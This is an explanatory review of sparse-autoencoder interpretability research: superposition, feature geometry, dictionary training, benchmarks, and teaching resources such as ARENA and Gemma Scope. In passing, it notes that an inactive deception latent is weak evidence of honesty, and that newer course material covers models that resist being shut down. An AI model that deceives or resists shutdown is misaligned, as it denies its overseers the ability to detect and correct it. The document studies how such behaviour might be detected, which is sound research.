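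In *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* (June 2024), LessWrong user Robert AIZI objected that most of the time the "Golden Gate Bridge feature" is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge, because weak activations are far more common than strong ones. AIZI worried that feature names based on the strongest examples give "a false sense of security".

Templeton and colleagues had already answered that the largest activations have the most influence on the model. They had also found that rounding small activations down to zero can make latents more specific without much increase in the reconstruction error. This defense is reasonable, but it depends on how much the weak activations add up to. Suppose a latent fires 900 times at strength 0.5 on miscellaneous text and 100 times at strength 8 on its main topic. The weak firings are 90% of the cases and 36% of the total activation,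 which is too much to ignore. In the October 2023 paper, weighting each of the Arabic latent's activations by its strength showed that most of the total came from Arabic text.

In the discussion of *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, one participant explained why weak activations matter for tracing circuits. A later latent might add up the bridge latent and a latent for positive sentiment. We know why the later latent fires when the bridge latent is strong, but not when both inputs are weak, because nobody has worked out what a weak bridge activation means.

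Browser pages have an even larger gap, since they show the texts on which a latent fired but not those on which it should have fired. Bricken and colleagues found missed cases for the Arabic latent by looking at random Arabic text. It did not fire on five examples of the prefix "al-" (Arabic for "the"), where another latent for Arabic script fired. When the tokenizer split a character into two tokens, the latent usually fired only on the second, and yet another latent fired on the first. Over 40 million tokens, the correlation between the latent and a simple test for Arabic script was 0.74.

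The researchers could measure this because a computer can recognize Arabic script. Templeton and colleagues could not do the same for Claude's more abstract latents, because they could not collect an unbiased sample of texts about a concept, and a latent may stand for something narrower than its label. The Wikipedia sentences in several languages were only a basic check on the bridge latent. The problem is harder still for secrecy or deception, where a missed case could be dangerous, and an inactive latent is weak evidence that the model is being honest.

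## Courses, problem lists and open tools for newcomers

Anyone could browse latents on Neuronpedia, but doing research on sparse autoencoders required a research problem, code and a trained dictionary. In 2022, newcomers could easily find only the problems. By the end of 2024, all three were free online, along with a course on how to use them.

### Forty-five problems about superposition

Around New Year 2023, Nanda's *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* devoted a post to superposition, with 45 problems graded by difficulty from A to D. People could use a shared spreadsheet to sign up for problems and find collaborators. The first 20 problems concern toy models, and many are small changes to the 2022 experiments. One of the easier problems is to train the network to compute the AND of pairs of binary inputs, which is close to the task that Hänni and colleagues later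 analyzed. The harder ones include looking for the toy model's geometric shapes in a real model's residual stream, and training a small language model with so many neurons that superposition might disappear.

None of the 45 involves training a sparse autoencoder, which Conjecture had reported on only weeks before. Nanda suggested finding a feature's direction by training a linear probe, a classifier that predicts one chosen property from the activations and so only works for features somebody has already thought of.

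Nanda also warned that toy models are harder to work with than they look. In his first attempt, he put the ReLU on the hidden layer instead of the output, and training made it useless, a problem Elhage and colleagues had noted.

He later added a note at the top of the post saying that work on sparse autoencoders "substantially changes the landscape of what problems matter here". The note recommends reading about autoencoders first, which pointed later readers to dictionary learning before they chose a project, but it does not go through the problems one by one.

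### ARENA and MATS

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a four- to five-week in-person course whose exercises are all free online. Its creator, Callum McDougall, also wrote the code behind Neuronpedia's latent pages. The 2023 syllabus for ARENA 2.0 included replicating Anthropic's superposition results as optional material, but did not mention sparse autoencoders. By December of that year, McDougall had written *Intro to Superposition & Sparse Autoencoders* for the next edition.

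Most of these exercises were about the toy model. Students trained it, varied the sparsity and correlation of its features, and then trained autoencoders on its hidden activations. With resampling to revive dead latents, every autoencoder eventually recovered all five of the toy model's features, so beginners first saw the method in a case where it worked completely.

In October 2024, McDougall expanded the material and recommended a new, larger set to most people. The toy model, which had been the main subject less than a year earlier, was now a short opening section that students could probably skip. In the longest section, students loaded released dictionaries, rebuilt the parts of a feature browser's page, and searched for the latents involved in a known circuit.

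The ARENA course followed research trends as well as influencing them. According to *How ARENA course material gets made*, an interpretability topic should normally be an active area of research, and the course left out causal tracing, an influential technique, because few people were still working on it. The addition of autoencoders to the syllabus is therefore good evidence that researchers had already turned to them, and weaker evidence that teaching caused researchers to do so.

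MATS is a full-time program in which participants spend several months writing a paper and check in weekly with an experienced researcher. Nanda (2025) wrote in *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher* that people completely new to the field often publish at a top conference within a few months of joining his group there. A deadline that short probably favors projects with a measurable result and a published baseline, and sparse autoencoders offered both.

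### What the released dictionaries supplied

In June 2024, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI published *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. They trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations and found that reconstruction error fell predictably as dictionaries grew. They released smaller dictionaries for GPT-2, but outsiders could do little with the large one without access to GPT-4's activations.

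Two months later, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released *Gemma Scope*, a freely downloadable set of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models. It covers the attention output, MLP output and residual stream at every layer of the two smaller models. In December 2025, Google DeepMind released *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), which does the same for the whole Gemma 3 family.

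| Model | Latents per dictionary, at every layer | Largest dictionaries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B (26 layers) | 16,384 and 65,536 | 1,048,576, at three layers |
| Gemma 2 9B (42 layers) | 16,384 and 131,072 | 1,048,576, at three layers |
| Gemma 2 27B (46 layers) | none | 131,072, at three layers |
| Gemma 3, five sizes from 270M to 27B | 16,384 and 262,144 | about 1 million, at four layers |

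The first release covered two dictionary sizes at three places in each of 68 layers, for 408 combinations. Most combinations had dictionaries at several sparsity levels, which brought the total to more than 2,000. The project used over 20% as much compute as training GPT-3.

A student could not have trained these dictionaries alone. For a dictionary of 131,072 latents, one training step on 4,096 activation vectors took 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's TPU chips. At that speed, training on 8 billion vectors takes about a day. The stored activations for a single place in one layer of the 9B model filled about 110 terabytes.

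The second release also included transcoders, which predict an MLP layer's output from its input, and dictionaries that span several layers. Both are meant for tracing how latents in one layer affect those in the next.

### From loading a model to drawing a curve

Two free libraries do most of the work in a first project. TransformerLens, which Nanda started, lets users read and change a model's activations at any named point while the model runs. SAELens, which Joseph Bloom started, loads and trains dictionaries. A beginner using GPT-2 Small might go through these steps:

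1. Load the model in TransformerLens, run it on some text, and save the activation vectors x from the residual stream entering layer 8.
2. Load a dictionary for that point in SAELens. The instructions for Google's *Gemma Scope 2* show that this takes one command with two settings, the name of the release and the name of the dictionary.
3. Run each x through the dictionary to get its latents f and its reconstruction x̂.
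4. Count the latents that are not zero on each token and take the average. Researchers call this number L0.
5. Measure the error as the fraction of variance unexplained, where x̄ is the average activation vector: FVU = Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖². A perfect dictionary scores 0, and one that always returns the average scores 1.
6. Put x̂ back into the model in place of x and measure how much worse the model predicts the next token.
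7. Repeat with dictionaries of the same size trained with different sparsity penalties, and plot each one as a point, with L0 along the bottom and error up the side.

The points form a curve because a stronger penalty leaves fewer latents active and raises the error. The best results are in the bottom left corner, with few active latents and little error.

The two measures of error can disagree. Lieberum and colleagues found roughly similar FVU at all three places in a layer, but replacing the residual stream did more damage to the model's predictions. They suspected this was because every later layer depends on the residual stream, while each attention or MLP output is only a small part of it.

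### Why so many people improved the curve

A new method counts as an improvement if its curve of error against L0 lies below the old one. The original sparse autoencoder had obvious room for improvement because its L1 penalty makes latents undershoot, as when the dog feature's true strength of 3 was estimated as 2.5. Correcting the undershoot removes the error while L0 stays at 1, so the point moves straight down.

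Gemma Scope's dictionaries avoid the undershoot by using a different activation function and penalty:

JumpReLU(z) = z if z > θ, otherwise 0

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

Each latent learns its own threshold, θ. Values above it pass through unchanged, and values below it become zero. The term ‖f‖₀ is the number of active latents, so an active latent at 3 adds the same penalty as one at 2.5. This makes training harder, because moving a threshold slightly usually leaves the count unchanged and therefore provides no gradient for adjusting it. Lieberum and colleagues had to use approximate gradients instead.

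There are many other ways to allocate a limited number of active latents. Gao and colleagues' TopK method keeps the K largest latent activations for each token. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) also describes Gated autoencoders, which compute separately whether a latent fires and how strongly. BatchTopK sets one limit for a whole batch of tokens, and AdaptiveK sets the number according to the input's estimated complexity.

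In a 2024 progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported testing changes to the training procedure. One was "ghost grads", Anthropic's newer method for dealing with dead latents, which became competitive with resampling only after the team scaled its effect by the share of dead latents. They tried several other suggestions from Anthropic and adopted one, an optimizer setting that sometimes helped and sometimes made no difference. They also promised a paper on a new architecture that looked like a "moderate Pareto-improvement", meaning less error at the same sparsity, or fewer latents at the same error.

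The curve was attractive largely because nothing better was available. Lieberum and colleagues wrote that researchers still had no agreed measure of a dictionary's quality. The DeepMind team had hoped to test ideas faster on the 2022 toy model, where the right answers are known, but found it "too toy" to be an interesting stand-in for a language model. A student could compute the curve for a new method without right answers or human ratings, then compare it with the curves of released dictionaries. But a wider dictionary usually lowers the curve too, so there was no clear point at which to stop improving it.

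The curve was still an incomplete measure. In one experiment, the DeepMind team kept a dictionary's directions but replaced its encoder with a search for the best few latents on each input. Directions from dictionaries trained with many active latents were better, even when the search could use only a few. So a dictionary with good directions can get a poor curve because of its encoder. Human raters also found latents from the JumpReLU, TopK and Gated methods about equally interpretable, although JumpReLU had a slightly better curve.

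### How many people did this work

The best available count comes from Lamsiyah and colleagues, who reviewed 138 studies of sparse autoencoders for language and related uses.

| Year | Studies included | Mainly about dictionary design |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 | 1 |
| 2024 | 18 | 5 |
| 2025 | 53 | 12 |
| 2026, to 12 October | 66 | 10 |

They warn that this is not a growth curve, because they chose the studies for a critical review, searched mainly for work from 2024 onwards, and dated each study by its published version. Cunningham's September 2023 study, for example, is dated 2024. The share of studies mainly about dictionary design fell from 28% in 2024 to 15% in 2026. That is consistent with a loss of interest in small refinements, but the sample is too small and selective to establish one.

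A count for the wider field is even lower. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports that Web of Science listed 3 publications under "mechanistic interpretability" for 2022, 9 for 2023 and 23 for 2024. It listed 1,963 under "explainable artificial intelligence" for 2024. Much interpretability research appeared as web articles, preprints and forum posts, which a database of journals and conference proceedings largely misses.

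Good yearly figures for downloads of the dictionaries, or for MATS projects on sparse autoencoders, are hard to find. Kaieda (2026), in *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety*, reports that the course's code on GitHub had 1,223 stars and 777 copies in August 2026. Those totals cover the whole course and were taken on one day. Published work has clearly grown, but it is unclear how many newcomers started on autoencoders or how many stayed.

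### Different advice by 2025 and 2026

By January 2025, listing the field's problems had become a joint effort. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) was written by more than twenty researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research, several universities and other groups.

Nanda's September 2025 guide still lists sparse autoencoders (SAEs) among four essential techniques, but he wrote that beginners "only need to write code that uses an SAE", not code that trains one. He thought the field was at the "tail end of a fad" for incremental SAE papers, including some of his own. These papers made small changes to the architecture, gave first demonstrations, or picked a task and looked at what an SAE did on it. He wrote that they had made sense while each one taught researchers something new. He still recommended SAEs for exploring a strange behavior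 when nobody knows what to look for, and he welcomed versions that fix a conceptual problem.

One of his starter exercises needs no dictionary. The student uses 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, written by a language model, to build the simple kind of steering vector that Templeton and colleagues compared with latents, then checks whether the vector makes the model's answers happier.

The problem lists that came with DeepMind's dictionaries also moved away from improving sparse autoencoders. The 2024 list has a section on improving them and includes the question of whether they find the "true" concepts in a model. In 2025, McDougall and colleagues dropped both, wrote that they were "less excited" about research into new architectures, and added problems about unfaithful reasoning and hidden goals. Users also no longer had to study the curve to choose a dictionary. *Announcing Gemma Scope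 2* recommends 262,144 latents, with 30 to 60 active at a time, for most people who want to find features linked to a behavior.

ARENA kept its autoencoder exercises and added material on other topics. *New ARENA material*, from early 2026, splits the autoencoder exercises into one set on using individual dictionaries and another on circuits. It adds a set on linear probes, the method Nanda had suggested three years earlier, and a chapter on topics such as models that resist being shut down. By August 2026, three of the twelve sets in the interpretability chapter were about sparse autoencoders. Kaieda was working through the one on superposition, where students can watch five features settle into a pentagon, and planned to try autoencoders on language models next.

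## Whether real models store features as the toy model did

If real networks store features as the 2022 toy model did, they should hold more features than dimensions, arrange them in regular shapes and give each feature one direction. A layer should also be able to hold more features when fewer are active at once, and neurons should mix meanings because the layer lacks room to keep them separate. Only the prediction that networks hold more features than dimensions has held up more or less as stated, and the most direct evidence for it comes from the last step of the network.

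### More features than dimensions

The earliest evidence came from linear probes. As Garg and colleagues recount, Alain and Bengio found in 2016 that linear classifiers could pick out features more easily from the deeper layers of vision models. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 probing study by Wes Gurnee and others as evidence that language models represent the language of a text linearly. But each successful probe covers only one property, so establishing superposition this way would take thousands of successful probes in a single layer, and the model might never use some of the properties they detect.

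In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) avoided this problem by treating every token in the vocabulary as a feature. A language model's last weight matrix has one row per token, and a token's score is the dot product of its row with the final activation vector. They examined this matrix in four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The vocabularies have 50,000 tokens or more, while the models are at most a few thousand dimensions wide. In the toy model, a dropped feature has an arrow of length near zero. They found no rows that short, so the models had not dropped any tokens.

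They also measured how much the rows overlap. The average squared overlap fell roughly in proportion to 1/m, where m is the width, although the data were too noisy for them to fit a line. For many more vectors than dimensions, 1/m is about the lowest average possible, so the rows are, on average, spread out about as evenly as they can be. Random directions reach this average too. But small groups of related tokens could overlap heavily without changing the average much. In a model 768 dimensions wide, it is about 0.0013, and if each of 50,000 tokens had 20 close relatives with an overlap of 0.5, those overlaps would add only 0.0001.

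Liu and colleagues then used superposition to explain scaling laws, the regular fall in a language model's loss as the model grows. They retrained the toy model on features of unequal frequency. To control how many features it stored, they used weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training. With strong decay, the network stored only the most frequent features, and its loss depended on how common the features it left out were. When they reversed the decay, so that training pushed every arrow towards length 1, the network stored all the features. The loss then fell roughly as 1/m for a wide range of frequency distributions.

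In the language models, the part of the loss that depends on width fell with width m as 1/m^(0.91 ± 0.04). Doubling the width therefore cuts that part by a factor of about 1.9, close to the 2 that the toy model predicts. But wider models are usually deeper too, and Liu and colleagues had to assume that the loss due to limited depth falls at a similar rate. They also cite an earlier theory that predicts the same 1/m law for a different reason, though they think it applies mainly to models with more parameters than they need. They could not say why language models store every token even without reversed weight decay. They suspect the cross-entropy loss is responsible, because it favors pushing a rare token's row away from the others over shrinking it to zero.

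The output matrix is also an easy place to find superposition. As Huben noted, two dimensions would be enough if a model only had to output one token at a time, because a plane contains any number of distinct directions. Packing features becomes difficult when a layer has to keep many of them readable at once, as the middle layers presumably do. The main evidence for superposition in those layers is still the large dictionaries of latents, and whether those latents are features of the model is a separate question.

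### What happened to the pentagons

Elhage and colleagues had expected correlations between features to distort the features' regular shapes. Prieto and colleagues tested this by training the same small network on real text. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a stretch of 20 lines or paragraphs from Wikipedia, so the features were known and were correlated as words are in real text.

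"Toy Models of Superposition" (2022) treats interference as noise for the ReLU to remove, but interference can help when features are correlated. Suppose two words nearly always appear together and have to share one dimension. If both have a weight of 0.71, each word adds about 0.5 to its own reading and 0.5 to the other's, so when both appear, both readings are correctly 1. If the weights had opposite signs, the contributions would cancel to zero. When only one of the words appears, both readings are 0.5, so the arrangement works only when the words appear together.

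In the trained network, "December" helped to reconstruct "Christmas" in this way. When "Beatles" was the only word in the input, the network barely reconstructed it. In real passages, the network's output explained more than half of the variance in whether "Beatles" was there, because the band members' surnames and other related words raised the output for it. The context improved the reconstruction in 81% of the passages that contained the word. A negative bias and the ReLU stopped the network from outputting "Beatles" whenever similar words appeared without it, so the network still used the mechanism from 2022.

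The directions formed clusters of related words, and the twelve months lay in order around a circle. This arrangement comes from the text, where January appears more often with December and February than with August. Seasonal words pointed towards the months they occur with. A linear decoder could recover the months, explaining 98% of their variance, even though no month's direction was at right angles to all the others.

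An experiment with twelve artificial features, correlated in a ring, produced both kinds of arrangement. With fewer than six dimensions, the network placed the features around a circle. With six to ten, it switched to opposite pairs, one of the arrangements from 2022, and with twelve it put every feature at right angles to the rest. Storing features at full length and filtering out the interference requires a total squared arrow length about equal to the number of features. Relying on correlations, as the circle does, requires only about the number of dimensions, so weight decay favours it. Topic clusters were clear in a network with 200 dimensions, faded at 800, and returned when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay.

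Both mechanisms can operate in the same network. In a version with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words reasonably well, and recovering another 4,073 required the ReLU. More than half of the 10,000 words were in neither group.

This network is still a toy, with one small layer that copies its input. It shows that realistic correlations are enough to replace pentagons with clusters and circles. The latents in Anthropic's dictionaries also cluster by topic, but the toy result doesn't establish that language models acquired their clusters for the same reason. Geometric patterns can also arise without superposition, so a plot of a model's activations isn't enough to identify their origin. Prieto and colleagues give an example. They trained a network to say in which direction one American city lies from another, using data in which no cities were correlated.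 The network learned each city's coordinates, and two linear probes could read them out, even for cities the probes had not been trained on. Removing the two directions the probes had found cut the network's accuracy from 98% to 22%.

### Circles, spokes and curves

Under the strict form of the linear representation hypothesis, each feature has a single direction and varies only in strength along it. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for features that need more than one direction. A meaningful plane could still hold two separate features, such as latitude and longitude, so they call a feature irreducible only if no rotation or shift of its coordinates splits it into parts that vary independently, or into parts that never occur together. A circle can't be split into independent parts because its coordinates constrain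 each other. For example, if the days of the week lie on a circle with Monday at (1, 0) and Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78), knowing the first coordinate leaves at most two options for the second.

They searched by grouping sparse autoencoder latents with similar directions, then reconstructing the activations from one group at a time and plotting the result. In GPT-2, the plots for three groups showed the days of the week, the months, and the years of the twentieth century in order around circles. These groups ranked 9th, 15th and 28th out of 1,000 on a combined score for irreducibility. Mistral 7B, a larger open model, also had circles for days and months.

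Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circles by giving them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 questions about days correctly and 125 of 144 about months. The researchers then moved the point on the circle from one day to another and replaced the rest of the activation vector with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer's activations with those from a prompt about the other day. GPT-2 has the same circle but answered only 8 of the 49 questions about days correctly, and random guessing would get 7. It can't use the circle for this task, so the shape alone isn't evidence of what a model does with it.

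Engels and colleagues also noticed that "very late on Monday" lay slightly towards Tuesday, which suggested that the circle represents time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in *Spokes, not a Ring* and found otherwise. As they moved an early-layer activation in Llama 3.1 8B around the circle at constant speed, the model's output barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days. The regions where it barely changed also extended inwards and outwards from each day, forming the "spokes" of the title.

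Clock times shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. The phrase "very rainy" shifted it by a similar amount. Gupta and colleagues then asked the model to complete sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation along the circle had almost no effect on the predicted hour, but moving it the same distance in the direction that separates late times from early ones changed the prediction by one to two hours. The model therefore does represent the time of day, but almost entirely outside the plane of the circle. Activations from ordinary web text did not fill the gaps between the days either.

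This brings the week closer to the toy model than it first appeared. Each of the seven spokes is a direction with a strength, and no token names two days at once, so the circle is reducible by the strict definition of Engels and colleagues. It could be described as seven ordinary features whose directions lie in calendar order, possibly because of correlations in the text. But Mistral's answers changed when the researchers moved the point around the circle, so the order still seems to matter for calendar arithmetic.

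A clearer exception is a quantity with many more values, the number of characters in the current line of text. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks this count to decide where to break lines in fixed-width text. The average activations for each count from 1 to 150 trace a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of its variation. The model therefore does not represent the count along a single direction, even though a linear probe can predict it almost perfectly (R² = 0.985).

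Ten latents cover the curve in overlapping stretches. For example, one fires when the line has about 35 to 55 characters, and the next when it has about 45 to 65. Usually two are active at a time, and their relative strengths indicate where the count falls between them. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* reports latents with similar hill-shaped responses in open models.

The curve is a compromise between giving 150 counts perpendicular directions, which would take 150 dimensions, and placing them on a single line, which wouldn't separate neighbouring counts well enough. Squeezing the counts into a few dimensions produces what Gurnee and colleagues call ringing: a count's direction overlaps positively with its neighbours, negatively with counts further away, and positively again beyond those. They identify this with interference. Replacing the six coordinates for one count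 with those for another changed where the model broke the line, and deleting them seriously worsened its predictions only when the next token was a line break, so the model does use the curve. The idea of overlapping directions still applies, but the order of the numbers determines the curve's shape.

Gurnee and colleagues regard the ten latents and the curve as two descriptions of the same thing. The latents come from an automatic method, while the curve needs fewer pieces. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) proved in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* that the difference in number can be large for features that fill a continuous range of directions. If only one latent may fire at a time, covering a full circle takes 32 latents for an error of at most 10% and 63 for an error of at most 5%, while seven separate directions would need only seven.

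Engels and colleagues proposed a revised superposition hypothesis, in which activations are sums of a few low-dimensional features in nearly perpendicular subspaces. An ordinary feature is the one-dimensional case. They found few clear examples of features with more than one dimension, and did not know whether such features are rare or their method had missed them. The well-studied cases are calendars and counts, where researchers knew in advance what order to look for.

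### How many active features a layer can read

The toy model's capacity depends on how many features are active at once, and Garg and colleagues worked out how for linear readings. Suppose a layer with d neurons stores m features, of which at most k are active on any input. One fixed linear map must read every feature to within an error ε, for every possible combination of k features. They proved that d on the order of k² log m is enough, and that d on the order of (k²/log k) × log(m/k) is necessary. An optimisation method from compressed sensing needs only about k log(m/k) neurons.

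The total number of features therefore matters much less than the number active. Going from a million features to a billion multiplies the sufficient width by 1.5, while going from 10 active features to 30 multiplies it by 9.

The upper bound covers the worst case that Edmonds described, in which all the overlaps add up. Each must then stay below ε/k, which random directions achieve once d is on the order of k² log m. The lower bound takes more work:

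1. Make a table of how strongly each feature's reading responds to each of the other features. Its rank, the number of independent rows, is at most d.
2. A table with ones on the diagonal and only tiny numbers elsewhere must have a high rank. If d is too small, every large enough group of features therefore contains a pair that interfere by more than ε/k.
3. A theorem about networks of pairs, due to Turán, then implies that some feature has at least 2k others interfering with it.
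4. At least k of these push its reading in the same direction. When exactly those k are active, the error exceeds ε.

Adding a bias and a ReLU to the reading barely improves the bound. The ReLU did make superposition worthwhile in the toy model, but that model minimised the average error, which can stay low despite failures on rare combinations. Shi and colleagues calculate that for two on-off features stored as opposites, the best linear reading always leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained. With a ReLU, the unexplained share shrinks towards zero as the features become rarer.

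Garg and colleagues also distinguish the direction that represents a feature from the direction that reads it. For example, if "cat" is represented by (1, 0) and "happy" by (0.6, 0.8), the two features overlap. Reading cat along (1, −0.75) and happy along (0, 1.25) still recovers both exactly, because each reading direction is perpendicular to the other feature. Overlap between two features is therefore harmless if later layers read them this way. The rows that Liu and colleagues compared are all reading directions, so their overlaps do not measure how much the tokens interfere.

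The quadratic bound can't be applied directly to language models, because the proof of the lower bound requires ε to be larger than about 2.2 × k^1.5/√m. With a million features (m) and an allowed error (ε) of 0.5, the proof covers at most 36 active features (k), whereas Anthropic's dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet had up to about 300 latents active on an average token.

Requiring a linear reading to work for every combination of features is also strict, since most combinations never occur. In *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, Vompa (2026) studied how many dimensions it needs to succeed with high probability on one given combination when the feature directions are random. The width then needs to grow only as k log m, as Edmonds had also found. For a million features (m) with 100 active (k), an allowed error of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure,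 Vompa's formula gives about 15,300 dimensions if we ignore noise, compared with about 2.2 million from Edmonds's formula for every combination.

A large language model could plausibly have 15,300 dimensions, so this calculation makes superposition with simple readings look practical. Its weak point is that it assumes random directions. In the dictionaries, related features point in similar directions and tend to be active together, so their interference adds up to more than chance would predict. As in the Beatles example, this interference can help in a familiar context, but Vompa points out that reasoning about an unusual combination such as "Christmas in July" has to work without that help.

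Features also have to overlap more in narrow models than in wide ones, since 16,000 features in 768 dimensions already overlap more than trillions do in 4,000 or more. Interference should therefore be worst in small models, which much of the research on superposition uses because they take less compute to study.

### Neurons that mix meanings for other reasons

Polysemantic neurons were the original reason to suspect superposition, but neurons can be polysemantic even when a model has enough of them to give each feature its own. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022), which appeared a month after the toy-model paper, already treats superposition as one of several forms of polysemanticity.

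Neurons can also become polysemantic by chance, even when the network has ample room, according to work by Lecomte and others that Shi and colleagues review. Because a network's weights start out random, some neurons happen to respond slightly to two unrelated features, and training can strengthen both responses. Such accidents need not be rare. If 100 features were each assigned at random to one of 1,000 neurons, about five pairs would share a neuron, even though about 900 neurons would remain unused. A neuron shared by chance is not evidence that features outnumber dimensions, and the network would lose nothing by separating the two features.

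Some neurons may only look polysemantic because words are ambiguous. A neuron that fires on "bank" in texts about rivers and in texts about money seems to have two unrelated meanings, but it may just detect the word. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy* (2026) argues that this confounds measures of superposition, since earlier studies did not check whether the inputs that activate a neuron share a word form. Word ambiguity can't explain polysemantic neurons in image models, such as the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cats and cars.

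Counting polysemantic neurons is therefore a poor way to estimate how much superposition a model has. The table compares this and the toy model's other predictions with what researchers have found.

| Prediction | Finding | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Networks store more features than they have dimensions | Every token has its own direction in the output matrices of four model families (Liu and colleagues) | Strong if tokens count as features; indirect for the middle layers |
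| Features form regular shapes such as pentagons | With realistic correlations, clusters and circles replace them (Prieto and colleagues) | Good for a small network trained on real text; only suggestive for language models |
| Each feature has one direction | Character counts lie on a curve in six dimensions (Gurnee and colleagues); days lie on a circle (Engels and colleagues) but behave like seven separate states (Gupta and colleagues) | Strong for these few cases, which researchers tested by intervention; unknown for features in general |
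| A layer can hold more features when fewer are active at once | Linear readings need a width nearly quadratic in the number active in the worst case (Garg and colleagues) and proportional to it in typical cases (Vompa) | Mathematical proof, but under assumptions that real models may not meet |
| Neurons mix meanings because room is short | Chance at the start of training and ambiguous words can also produce mixed neurons | Good evidence that other causes exist; their share in large models is unclear |

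## Whether sparse autoencoders find a model's own features

A layer can hold more features than dimensions even if no sparse autoencoder can list them. Probing and steering give good evidence that a model represents *some* things as directions. The 2022 plan to list every feature and check the list for danger depends on two stronger claims, that a model uses directions to represent everything it computes with and that each direction has one meaning a person can state.

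Either claim could fail in a network full of superposition. A model might write "big red ball" and never "red big ball" because of thousands of small tendencies between pairs of words, with no direction for the rule about adjective order. Or it might store a partial result halfway through a sum as a direction that matches nothing in the text, so nobody could name it from the texts on which it is active. A dictionary for such a model could still contain a latent for deception, but we could conclude much less from not finding one.

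The plan also depends on having the right list of features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones).

The claim about meaning is the hardest to test. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) checked whether the ten output tokens that each latent promotes most were alike in spelling, whether they were alike in embedding, and whether the latent's effect was concentrated on a few tokens. About a quarter of the latents in two Gemma 2 models passed all three tests. That fraction depends heavily on the cutoffs, which Liu and Deng set so that half the latents in one reference layer would pass each test. A latent that fails may still have a more abstract meaning. But the passing latents did have the predicted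 effect. Switching one off typically changed the score of its main token far more than switching off a comparable latent that had failed.

### Known features, high scores and poor recovery

Conjecture's autoencoders recovered nearly all the planted features in 2022, but with only two features per dimension. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues used 32 features per dimension, which is closer to the ratio in the dictionaries people train on language models. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions as features and built each activation vector from about 20 of them. They matched the autoencoders to the data, with 3,200 latents and about 20 active at a time. They counted a feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with some latent's direction was above 0.8.

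When every feature was equally common, three of the four designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and the nested "Matryoshka" design) explained about 67% of the variance in the activations but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK found 3 of 3,200. TopK, the fourth design, found 99.9%. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK's strict limit on active latents left less room for alternative solutions.

They then made some features more frequent than others, as is probably the case in language. All four designs now explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

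The 9% figure sounds worse than it is because it gives every feature the same weight. In this data, the most common features appear in about one input in 16 and the least common in about one in 300,000. The frequency formula implies that the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all occurrences, and the most common 43% for nearly 99%. A dictionary can therefore miss most features and still cover most of those that occur in a typical input. That is enough for many purposes, but not for a safety argument that depends on a complete list of features.

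The result with equal frequencies is better evidence that good reconstruction doesn't imply recovery, because the same explanation doesn't apply to it. But recovery may be harder in this test than in a real layer. The compressed-sensing formula k log(n/k), ignoring its constant, estimates that recovering 20 active features out of 3,200 takes 101 dimensions, and the test layer had 100. For a Gemma 2 2B dictionary with 160 of its 73,728 latents active, the formula gives about 980 dimensions, and the layer has 2,304. Still, TopK's success shows that the other three designs failed at a solvable problem.

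Korznikov and colleagues also left out correlations between features. A synthetic benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, which Shi and colleagues review, includes correlations, a hierarchy of features and uneven frequencies. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, but its dictionaries have only 4,096 latents, so they cannot recover every feature. Chanin also used this synthetic data to check the scores in SAEBench, a common set of tests for dictionaries. Chanin matched each latent to a different feature and found average cosine similarities of 0.56 to 0.79, depending on the dictionary, which is a partial resemblance and far from the clean recovery of 2022. Recovery rates from one of these generators don't carry over to another, let alone to a language model.

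### Dictionaries with random parts

Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so Korznikov and colleagues instead tested whether the usual scores differed between a trained dictionary and one that had been prevented from learning. They worked mainly on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and built three restricted versions. One kept its decoder directions at their random starting values, and another did the same with its encoder. In the third, which they call soft-frozen, each decoder direction could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.

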